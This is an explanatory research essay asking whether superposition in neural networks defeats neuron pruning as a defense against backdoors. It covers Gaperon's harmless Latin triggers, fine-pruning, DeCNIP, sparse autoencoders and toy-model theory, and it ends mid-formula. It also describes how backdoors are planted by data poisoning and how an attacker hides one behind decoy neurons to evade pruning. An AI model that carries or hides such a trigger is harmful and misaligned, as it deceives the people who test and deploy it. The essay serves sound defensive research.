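# Does superposition defeat neuron pruning as a defense against hidden triggered behaviors?

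## Backdoors, pruning and how networks store features

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One of the oldest defenses is pruning, which means finding and deleting the neurons (the network's basic internal units) that carry the trigger's effect. Pruning works only if the backdoor sits in some neurons that the network can do without. Research into the inner workings of trained networks has made this look doubtful. Networks appear to store more properties of their input than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, and a neuron in such a network may serve several unrelated functions. Whether pruning must therefore either miss the backdoor or ruin the model depends on a few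 distinctions that are easy to overlook.

### A harmless backdoor

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted safe backdoors for other researchers to study. According to *Gaperon* (2025), they mixed 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers into the pretraining text. Each sample was natural English containing a sequence of three Latin words, followed by a continuation in French or German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". When those words are appended to an English prompt, the model usually continues in French instead of English.

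The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior, which here means the share of English prompts with the Latin phrase that it continues in French. Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without the trigger. For an image classifier, this is the share of images it labels correctly, while for a language model researchers usually use benchmark scores instead. A defense has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. Achieving only one of these is easy, since damaging a network until it outputs gibberish would also stop it from switching to French.

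Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, as Gaperon's developers did to their own models, or by editing the weights of a finished model. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) assume a stronger attacker, a hostile firm to which a customer has outsourced the whole training job. The customer has some clean data for checking the returned network but doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate and can't tell when pruning has removed the backdoor.

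### What counts as a neuron

A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes each sum separately through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is the unit that outputs one of these final numbers, and that number is its activation.

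In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, each filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of numbers, one per position. The pruning literature treats that grid, called an output channel, as a single neuron. When Liu and colleagues prune a neuron, they remove one channel from a layer.

Language models use a different design, the transformer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately, take turns reading this vector and adding their output to it, so the stream is a running sum. The neurons sit inside the MLP layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation as

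MLP(x) = g(xU)V = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

where x is the residual stream, U and V are weight matrices, g is the activation function, nᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the row of V that belongs to it. Each neuron has a fixed vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the layer adds to the stream. Pruning neuron i deletes the term nᵢvᵢ and nothing else in that layer. Many current models use a gated version in which nᵢ is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through the activation function, and nᵢ can then be strongly negative as well as positive.

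It would be a mistake to call each coordinate of the residual stream a neuron too, because nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate a more meaningful direction than any other. If someone rotates the stream, replacing x with xR for some rotation matrix R, and adjusts the matrices around it to match, a layer that used to compute xU now computes (xR)(RᵀU). The result is the same because R and Rᵀ cancel, so the model's outputs are identical even though the coordinates have completely different values. *ARO* (2026) sets out the exact condition for modern transformers, which is that the same R has to go into every matrix that touches the stream, from the first embedding to the final output.

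The trick fails for neurons because the activation function acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU turns two neurons with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore special, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

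Contrary to the rotation argument, some residual coordinates do stand out in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. They ruled out the normalization layers and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still cites that explanation. The 2023 models trained about as well when random rotations scrambled the axes, which suggests that transformers don't need these unusual coordinates.

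### Choosing neurons and removing them

In every neuron-level defense, the defender scores each neuron to choose which ones to act on, then removes them by setting their output to zero or damping it.

In fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls by more than a set amount. The rationale is that a backdoor occupies spare capacity, so its neurons should be mostly inactive when no trigger is present. The defender then briefly retrains the network on clean data, a step known as fine-tuning. This can repair damage from the pruning and also erase whatever is left of the backdoor, so a good final result doesn't show whether pruning or fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

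DeCNIP, a recent method for language models, chooses neurons differently. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for strings of tokens that act like the trigger. They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without those strings, and flag the neurons whose activation jumps or changes sign. They multiply each flagged neuron's weights by a damping factor between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes the neuron. DeCNIP also damps some outputs of the matrix V. The paper counts these outputs as neurons, but strictly they are coordinates of the sum of the neurons' vectors, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

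Pruning involves choosing neurons and then removing them, and either step can fail. The defender may choose the wrong neurons and leave the backdoor intact, or choose the right ones but be unable to remove them without harming the model because it needs them for something else.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

The case against pruning starts from the idea of a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The word has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and worked with a slightly circular one, on which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. What they assume about format is more definite. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and a layer's activation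 vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Pruning would be simple if every feature's direction lined up with a neuron axis, but a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a bit of the others. Most features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs, so the extra features are often worth the interference.

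*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the features are recovered perfectly even though there are three of them in two dimensions. If all three are present equally, their directions sum to zero, and the layer looks the same as when no features are present. The scheme works as long as that combination is rare.

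The readout method also matters. Shi and colleagues also store two on-or-off features in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. A readout with a ReLU gets close to perfect as the features become rarer, but a linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either one. A linear test can therefore do badly on a feature that is present.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. AISafety.info gives the example of a neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one cause of polysemantic neurons but not the only one, although people often treat these neurons as evidence of superposition.

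Take a layer with two neurons and two features, French and dog. In the tidy arrangement French has the direction (1, 0) and dog has (0, 1), one neuron each. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, so that French is (0.71, 0.71) and dog is (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature involves both neurons, and each neuron responds to both features. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, there are two features in two dimensions, and reading off one picks up nothing of the other. There is no superposition at all. (The example needs a neuron with a negative output. A plain ReLU layer can't supply one, but the gated layers of current language models can.)

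Pruning still does badly, because the features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose French is present at full strength and the defender deletes the first neuron, leaving (0, 0.71). Reading along the French direction now gives 0.5, so half the feature has survived. Reading along the dog direction also gives 0.5, although the input never mentioned a dog. Subtracting the French direction instead would have removed French completely and left dog unchanged.

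Training can also produce neurons that each respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work on networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights sometimes still put several features on the same neuron, and the pressure toward sparse activations then keeps them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real trained models comes from superposition rather than these other causes.

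### Spread and overlap

Spread is the number of neurons that carry a given feature. Overlap is how much the backdoor and the network's ordinary behavior depend on the same components. People often confuse the two when they argue about pruning.

A feature can have a lot of spread and no overlap, or the reverse. For example, a trigger feature might use 500 neurons equally, none of which does anything else. A defender who found all 500 could delete them without harming the model's other abilities. The only difficulty would be finding them, because each carries so little of the signal that it may not stand out. A different backdoor might depend on three neurons that are easy to spot but that the model also uses for half of its French, so deleting them would damage its French.

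Superposition doesn't determine whether a backdoor's feature shares neurons with other features. A layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so some sharing is hard to avoid, but any particular feature may still line up with one neuron. In the trained toy models of Elhage and colleagues, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the least important weren't represented at all. One has to examine the network in question to find out how it represents a backdoor's feature.

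Backdoor and normal behavior can also share neurons without superposition. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack on their own defense. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the deleted neurons as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs now activate the same small set of neurons, so a defender who prunes the quiet ones removes only decoys. The attacker forces this sharing by removing spare capacity, without assuming anything about how the network arranges its features. Sharing can also arise without being forced. For example, a trigger that switches a model to French can use the mechanisms the model already has for writing French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) find that the Gaperon triggers share attention heads with ordinary language processing.

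Interference depends on the angle between two feature directions, whereas overlap depends on which parts of the network two behaviors use. In the 45-degree example, the French and dog features have zero interference but share every neuron in the layer.

### Tools for looking past neurons

If features are directions, a defender might look for the directions and forget about neurons. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and its decoder adds the entries back together:

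Encoder: z = ReLU(xE + e)

Decoder: x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training learns E, e, b and the directions dⱼ by rewarding a reconstruction x̂ that is close to x while keeping most of the z's at zero. Variants replace the ReLU with other functions that also set most z's to zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has coordinates, which lets it represent features in superposition. Researchers also call these entries features, but they are estimates of the network's real features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split one real feature into several entries, and that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored nearly as well as properly trained ones on several common tests.

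Researchers intervene on an entry to find out what it does. Ablation sets zⱼ to zero, rebuilds the activation without it and runs the rest of the model. The rebuilding is never perfect and may break the backdoor by itself, so Antoun and colleagues count an ablation only if the model still switches language at least half the time with the full reconstruction in place. Clamping instead fixes zⱼ at a reference value, such as its average on clean inputs. Steering adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activation or subtracts it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses steering in both directions. It subtracts on triggered prompts to test whether the behavior depends on the feature, and adds on clean prompts to test whether the feature is enough to produce the behavior.

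Activation patching works on any component, with or without an SAE. One runs the model on two inputs, copies a component's activation from the first run into the second, and sees how the output changes. Lasnier and colleagues used prompts with the real Latin trigger for the first run and prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length for the second. For each attention head they computed

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head patched from real-trigger runs) − log p(y | fake trigger)

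where y is the first token of the continuation in the target language. A large Δ means that the head carries information that separates the real trigger from the fake one.

### The question

Superposition could make the choosing step fail, the removing step fail, both or neither. Choosing would fail if superposition spread the backdoor's feature so thinly across neurons that no neuron's score stood out, or if the neurons carrying it also carried other features that kept them active on clean inputs. Removing would fail if the correctly chosen neurons also carried features that the model needs. Both steps could still work, even in a layer full of superposition, because the backdoor's feature may sit on a handful of neurons that the model can spare.

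Any failure of pruning could instead occur because the trigger activates mechanisms the model already uses for other purposes. Pruning them would then hurt the model even without superposition. The two explanations can look the same in an experiment, because in both cases clean accuracy falls along with the attack success rate. Distinguishing them requires evidence about which components the backdoor uses and what else those components do.

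## The argument that superposition defeats neuron pruning

At full strength, the argument has four steps:

1. The backdoor is a feature. The trigger adds a particular direction to the network's activations, and later layers respond to that direction by producing the planted behavior.
2. The network stores this feature in superposition.
3. The feature therefore spreads over many neurons, and ordinary features use the same neurons.
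4. So there is no set of neurons whose removal stops the backdoor and spares everything else.

The first two steps probably hold for many backdoored language models, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Superposition forces features to share neurons, but it doesn't force any one feature to spread over many of them. Even a widely spread backdoor can stop working when pruning removes part of its signal.

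### The backdoor as a feature

Gaperon, the model family with the harmless Latin triggers, provides good evidence for the first step. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal stays in the residual stream, but in a subspace perpendicular to the direction for natural French. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a text's language from the activations, still label the triggered text as English at that stage. The residual stream therefore represents the trigger's presence separately from whether the text is French, which is roughly what the argument requires.

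The fit is imperfect partly because a subspace can have more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues note that some concepts in language models take up several dimensions or lie along curves. That would give the defender more to remove, so it hardly helps pruning. A bigger gap is that this evidence concerns the residual stream, while pruning acts on neurons inside the MLP layers. A signal perpendicular to French in the stream could still come from neurons that also contribute to the French signal.

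### Rare but important features

Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they can't establish the second step, because they also arise without superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It adds that methods like sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't prove the hypothesis either.

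There is decent indirect evidence for superposition in language models. One theory based on toy models predicts that under strong superposition a model's loss falls as 1/width, which is an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open language models. However, their analysis treats tokens as the features and covers only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into word predictions, and not the layers a defender would prune. Elhage and colleagues give a more intuitive argument. Language models store information about people whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a model with a limited number of neurons would benefit a lot from packing such rare features together.

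Even if large models use superposition heavily, the argument works only if the backdoor's own feature is in superposition. The best guide to whether it would be is the 2022 toy-model work of Elhage and colleagues. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled how often each feature was present and its importance, meaning how much an error on it counted.

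With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped the least important one. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

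The reason is a trade-off in the loss. For a network without an activation function, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between the ones the network keeps. In this linear case it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. A ReLU changes that, because it makes negative interference free whenever only one feature is present. The rarer the features, the more often that happens, so the better sharing looks.

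A model can also leave out a single feature because it is rare. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues kept four of the five features present 5% of the time and varied the frequency of the fifth. Once the fifth was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed. The four common features formed two opposed pairs, and the model did not represent the rare one.

Applying this to triggers takes some inference. A trigger almost never occurs in clean data, so training only on clean data would not reward a network for representing it. The trigger is still rare in poisoned data, but a model that fails to detect it gets the whole continuation wrong, so the feature is important in the toy model's terms.

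A small calculation shows which way this pushes. Take one dimension and two on-off features, which the network can store in opposite directions as in the example from Shi and colleagues. An ordinary feature is present in 5% of training examples and has importance 1. The trigger is present in 0.1% of them, independently of the ordinary feature, and has importance 10. The expected losses are:

- drop the trigger: 10 × 0.001 = 0.01
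- drop the ordinary feature: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05
- store both in opposite directions: (1 + 10) × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00055

Sharing causes errors only when both features are present and cancel out, so it easily beats dropping the trigger. In general, it does better as long as the ordinary feature's frequency is below I/(1 + I), where I is the trigger's importance. This threshold is 91% in this example. The trigger's own frequency doesn't affect the comparison. It did matter in the pentagon, because neighboring directions there are only 72 degrees apart and overlap, so common features disturb the rare feature's reading even when the rare feature is absent.

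If this carries over to real networks, a trigger in a crowded layer should share dimensions with other features. It would get its own dimension only if it were both important and fairly common in the training data. The network must represent the trigger somehow, or the backdoor wouldn't work.

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions along the same dimension. Gaperon's triggers appeared in natural English text, so a trigger feature could share neurons with a feature for, say, Python code with little interference. A defender who pruned the shared neurons and then tested only the model's English might not notice the damage. This too is an inference from toy models.

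If a network has enough dimensions for every feature, the trigger can have its own without displacing another feature, and superposition offers no benefit. Fine-pruning relies on a similar assumption when it looks for dormant backdoor neurons. However, a dimension used only for the trigger may not correspond to a single neuron.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained one-layer networks on 100 on-off inputs, only a few of which were active at a time. The networks had to compute, for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, whether both were on. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, the network used every neuron for every pair. So even when a network has room for a separate set of backdoor neurons, training may not produce one.

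### From sharing to spread

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the sharing in step 3 follows from the pigeonhole principle, but this concerns overlap across the whole layer. If the one dimension in the calculation above is a single neuron that can go negative, the trigger and its partner are in superposition and overlap completely, yet each has a spread of exactly one.

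When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the compressed layer, giving it proper neurons, the features lined up with small groups of them. With ten features and five neurons, when features were common, the network gave some of them one neuron each and dropped the rest. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features. Elhage and colleagues expected that adding more features would eventually produce denser codes.

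That network only had to store features and reconstruct them, whereas neurons in a real model also compute new ones. A layer of m neurons can store exponentially many sparse features, but a network of that width, with fixed depth and precision, can compute only on the order of m²/log m of them, according to a result by Adler and Shavit that Shi and colleagues review. The bound applies to architectures that must handle a whole family of tasks, and a network that does one specialized job may need fewer neurons. Still, the bound is a reason not to use the exponential figure to estimate how many features share a layer's MLP neurons.

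Researchers have disputed whether trained networks compute in superposition at all. A toy network with 50 neurons seemed to compute a ReLU for each of 100 inputs, but Bhagat and colleagues argued that this apparent success came mostly from a term in the task that mixed the inputs together. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts the exchange.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment without the mixing term. When trained with the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the 100 functions. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which gives large mistakes more weight, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

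They also checked that these small groups of neurons identify the features. For every pair of features with groups of the same size, they moved the hidden values that the first feature produced onto the second feature's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature every time. So this network has a lot of overlap but little spread, and someone who wanted to delete a given feature would need to find about half a dozen neurons. Language models train on neither of the two losses, so it is unclear which is the better guide to them. Near-Floor Geometry also mentions perturbation experiments by the same two researchers that point to feature-specific error correction in large language models. Theorists have proposed this mechanism as a way to control interference when networks compute in superposition.

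Newgas's network is at the other extreme. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, around 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern, and about three quarters of the weights are positive. For a given pair of inputs, 56% of the layer's neurons have positive weights on both. In Newgas's simplified account of the circuit, these neurons supply the whole signal when both inputs are on. Neurons with one positive and one negative weight cancel the false alarm that a single input would otherwise cause.

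Suppose the two inputs are the two words of a trigger. A defender would have to delete more than half the layer to silence the backdoor completely. Deleting only the canceling neurons would make things worse, because one word alone would then give a reading of 0.6 instead of 0 (the full trigger gives 1). If real backdoors looked like this, the argument against pruning would be very hard to rebut.

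Some evidence from a real model favors small groups of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They scored each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the choice of verb and took the highest-scoring ones. First they replaced all the other neurons' activations with their averages and checked that the model still preferred the right verb. Then they replaced only the chosen neurons' activations and checked that the preference disappeared.

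In a model with around 459,000 neurons, about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder features did no better. But in an initial comparison, groups of coordinates from the MLP layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than groups of neurons to do as well. DeCNIP, the pruning method for language models, damps these output coordinates, among other things.

The second test is close to a pruning experiment, and it worked. But Arora and colleagues didn't ask what else the 200 neurons do, so the result is evidence about spread but not overlap. Verb agreement is also common and important in nearly all text. In the toy models, features like that get their own dimensions, but a rare trigger may not.

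Even if a backdoor sits on a few neurons, the defender has to find them again in each model. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of toy networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Both networks in a pair store many of the same features but arrange them differently across their neurons, and almost no neuron in one has a close match in the other. A list of backdoor neurons from one poisoned model would therefore probably be useless for finding them in another.

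### How much signal pruning removes

The last step, that no removable set exists, depends on some simple algebra. Let b be the direction that the trigger writes into a layer's neurons, and let r be the direction along which later layers read it, both of length 1. When the trigger is present at strength t, it adds t·b to the activations. Let mⱼ be 1 if the defender keeps neuron j and 0 if they prune it. The backdoor signal that survives is

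S = t · Σⱼ mⱼrⱼbⱼ

so each neuron contributes rⱼbⱼ, and pruning it removes that contribution. If rⱼbⱼ is negative for some neuron, pruning it makes the backdoor stronger.

In a layer with 64 neurons where r = b, neuron j carries a share bⱼ² of the signal. If b is evenly spread, each neuron carries 1/64, so pruning 16 neurons leaves 75% of the signal, and getting below 10% requires pruning 58. If b sits on one neuron, pruning that neuron removes the whole signal. In an intermediate case, four neurons carry half the squared weight and the other 60 share the rest, so pruning those four removes half the signal.

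The same formula applies to ordinary features, with their own directions. If they are also evenly spread, pruning 58 neurons leaves them with about 9% of their strength too. Every feature then loses the same share whichever neurons the defender prunes, so no choice weakens the backdoor more than it weakens the other features. Pruning can also make perpendicular features interfere, as it did with French and dog. Suppose two evenly spread features have weights that agree in sign on 32 neurons and disagree on the other 32. If the defender prunes 16 of the neurons where they disagree, reading one feature picks up 25% of the other.

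So the argument's conclusion does follow when all the features are evenly spread, but not from superposition in general.

The defender also doesn't need to remove the whole signal. A language model switches to French only if the French continuation scores higher than the English one, so the planted behavior has something like a threshold. Suppose it needs 60% of the full signal. In the layer where four neurons carry half the signal, pruning those four is enough, because the other 60 carry only 50%. If the signal were spread evenly across all 64, the defender would have to prune 26.

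Partial removal is less useful against a backdoor with a large safety margin. If the trigger produces ten times the signal that the behavior needs, the defender has to cut that signal below 10% of its original strength. Even if four neurons carry half the weight, that means pruning more than 50 of the 64. An attacker who trains the backdoor to be very reliable may give it a margin like this, although the toy models don't show how large the margin would be.

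Ordinary features can also have thresholds and safety margins, which helps the defender. If one of the 100 features in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's 50-neuron network were a backdoor, deleting all five or six of its neurons would remove it completely. Based on the averages they report, about half of the other 99 features would each lose one neuron, or somewhat less than a fifth of their signal. If the backdoor needed more than half its signal to work, deleting three neurons would be enough to disable it, and only about 30 other features would lose anything. Whether pruning "defeats" this backdoor depends on whether the other features can tolerate a loss of that size. The toy network doesn't show whether they can, but the defender's position is far less hopeless than the four-step argument implies.

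The alternative is to remove the direction itself. Projecting b out means replacing the activations h with

h′ = h − (b·h)b

which removes the whole backdoor signal no matter how b is spread. An ordinary feature loses the square of its cosine with b, so at a cosine of 0.1 it loses about 1% of its strength.

A figure of 1% is about right for a crowded layer whose features are well arranged. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap between features. For a layer of 64 neurons with 176 or more features, this bound implies an average squared cosine of at least 1%. In the best arrangement, the average stays below 1/64, or about 1.6%, however many features there are.

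The same mathematics explains why pruning is so inefficient by comparison. In an ideal arrangement of 640 features on 64 neurons, removing any single direction, whether b or the axis of one neuron, destroys ten features' worth of signal in total. Projecting out b removes the entire backdoor, which accounts for one of those ten, and the other nine are spread over the remaining 639 features. Pruning one neuron destroys just as much signal, but removes only 1/64 of the backdoor if the backdoor is spread evenly across the neurons.

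However, the defender has to know b. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates it by comparing 100 prompts with triggered versions of the same prompts, which is easy only for someone who already has the trigger. Cosines in real models can also be far above 0.1. For one backdoor that makes a Qwen model refuse requests, the estimated direction overlaps the model's ordinary refusal subspace by 0.73, because the planted behavior is itself refusal. At a cosine of 0.73, projection would remove 53% of an ordinary feature's strength.

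Pruning sometimes fails in the way the argument predicts. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The attack is "clean-label", meaning every poisoned training example keeps its correct label. The defense pruned one late layer, as in fine-pruning but without the retraining, and stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by four points. In three combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate did not change. In the others it fell by at most 28 points, and the largest drops were within the variation between training runs.

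According to the paper, the network learned the trigger with the same neurons it already used for clean inputs, so there were no dormant neurons to find. This overlap could occur with or without superposition. The experiment also pruned neurons in only one order, starting with the quietest. If the backdoor depended mostly on a few busy neurons, this order would have reached them last, or not at all within the four-point budget. The result is therefore evidence against looking for the backdoor among quiet neurons, but pruning a different set might still have worked.

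## Evidence from image and speech classifiers that a few neurons carry the trigger

The spiking-network defense failed when it deleted the least active neurons first. Liu and colleagues introduced that rule in 2018 for ordinary image and speech classifiers, where it worked. Researchers have since found better ways to choose which neurons to delete. In many image classifiers, they can now stop a backdoor by deleting less than 1% of the neurons, with little loss of accuracy.

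The original rule assumes that a backdoor occupies spare capacity, since the network learns it without getting worse at its real task. Gu and colleagues had already found neurons that activate only on triggered inputs, and Liu and colleagues found the same in their face and speech networks. If this is right, the backdoor uses few neurons and shares few of them with the real task, so pruning should be easy.

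### Dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in three networks. The first recognized 1,283 people from their faces, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The second recognized spoken digits, and a certain background noise made it answer one digit too high. The third sorted traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Its trigger was a Post-it note on the sign, and any wrong category counted as a success for the attacker.

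Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer, starting with the channels least active on clean inputs, and saw three rough phases. Pruning first removed channels that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and this changed nothing. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed channels that clean inputs activated, and accuracy dropped.

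The attack collapsed suddenly in all three networks, after the defense had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. That count includes all the idle channels from the first phase, so it doesn't mean that the backdoor occupied most of the layer. The sudden collapse could have come from a few strong neurons that sat close together in the ranking, or from a signal spread over many neurons, once the defense had deleted enough of them to push the total below the threshold for the planted behavior. It therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor was small.

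Liu and colleagues also tested stopping pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than four points. Pruning alone then cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Their main comparison adds fine-tuning, with and without pruning first. The last three rows show a harder case, in which their own attack makes the backdoor share neurons with clean inputs.

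| Network and backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 90% | 42% | 37% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and on traffic signs accuracy rose. On the ordinary backdoors, most of the drop in attack success seems to have come from pruning. On speech, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 77% to 13%, and the full procedure cut it to 2%.

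Fine-tuning alone did badly on two of the three ordinary backdoors. The explanation Liu and colleagues give follows from how training updates weights. Take a neuron with output a = ReLU(w·h + c), where h is the previous layer's output, w and c are the neuron's weights and constant, and L is the error on clean data. The gradients are

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a)h if w·h + c > 0, and 0 otherwise

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂s)a

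where u is the weight that carries the neuron's output into some sum s in the next layer. If no clean input ever activates the neuron, both gradients are zero on every example. Fine-tuning then leaves the neuron as it was, and the backdoor with it.

The face network is an exception, since fine-tuning alone removed its ordinary backdoor completely. Its backdoor neurons may have been weakly active on clean inputs rather than inactive. Or fine-tuning may have changed the earlier layers enough that the trigger no longer activated those neurons.

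### When the backdoor uses busy neurons

In the harder case, about 16% of the layer's channels in the face network were active on clean or triggered inputs, compared with about 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network.

Pruning alone failed on all three tasks. On faces, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% before the attack weakened. On speech, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with four points for the ordinary backdoor. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high while accuracy fell.

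This looks like what the superposition argument predicts, but the signal was concentrated in about 38 (15%) of the 256 channels in the speech network's last convolutional layer. A defender could list those channels by running clean inputs through the network. Pruning failed because the trigger shares those few channels with functions the model needs.

The shared neurons may well have been in superposition, since a few dozen channels had to handle two tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't test for that, and they mention simpler possibilities that don't require more features than neurons. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so the same neuron could signal a clean feature with a moderate value and the trigger with a very large one. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate.

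Fine-tuning can alter a backdoor like this because clean inputs activate its neurons, so their gradients are no longer zero. As the table shows, fine-pruning eliminated the shared-neuron backdoor on faces and speech and cut its attack success rate to 37% on traffic signs. But the clean data doesn't directly train the network to forget the trigger. The backdoor disappears as a side effect of retraining the weights it depends on, and Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee this will always happen.

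The speech result doesn't fit this explanation. If pruning removes only idle channels in this case, fine-tuning alone should work as well as fine-pruning, and the paper reports that it does. That is true for faces and nearly true for traffic signs. On speech, however, fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 52%, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero, so pruning must have helped in some way that the explanation doesn't cover.

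### Better ways to choose neurons

Later defenses mostly kept the idea that a few neurons matter but dropped the assumption that they are the least active. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked instead for fragile neurons by scaling each neuron's weights and bias slightly up or down, choosing the changes that most increased the error on clean images. These changes caused more errors in backdoored networks than in clean ones. The backdoored networks also tended to misclassify images as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the right small change can activate a dormant backdoor neuron.

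Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron j a multiplier mⱼ between 0 and 1 and chooses the multipliers to

minimize α·L(m) + (1 − α)·max L(m, perturbed)

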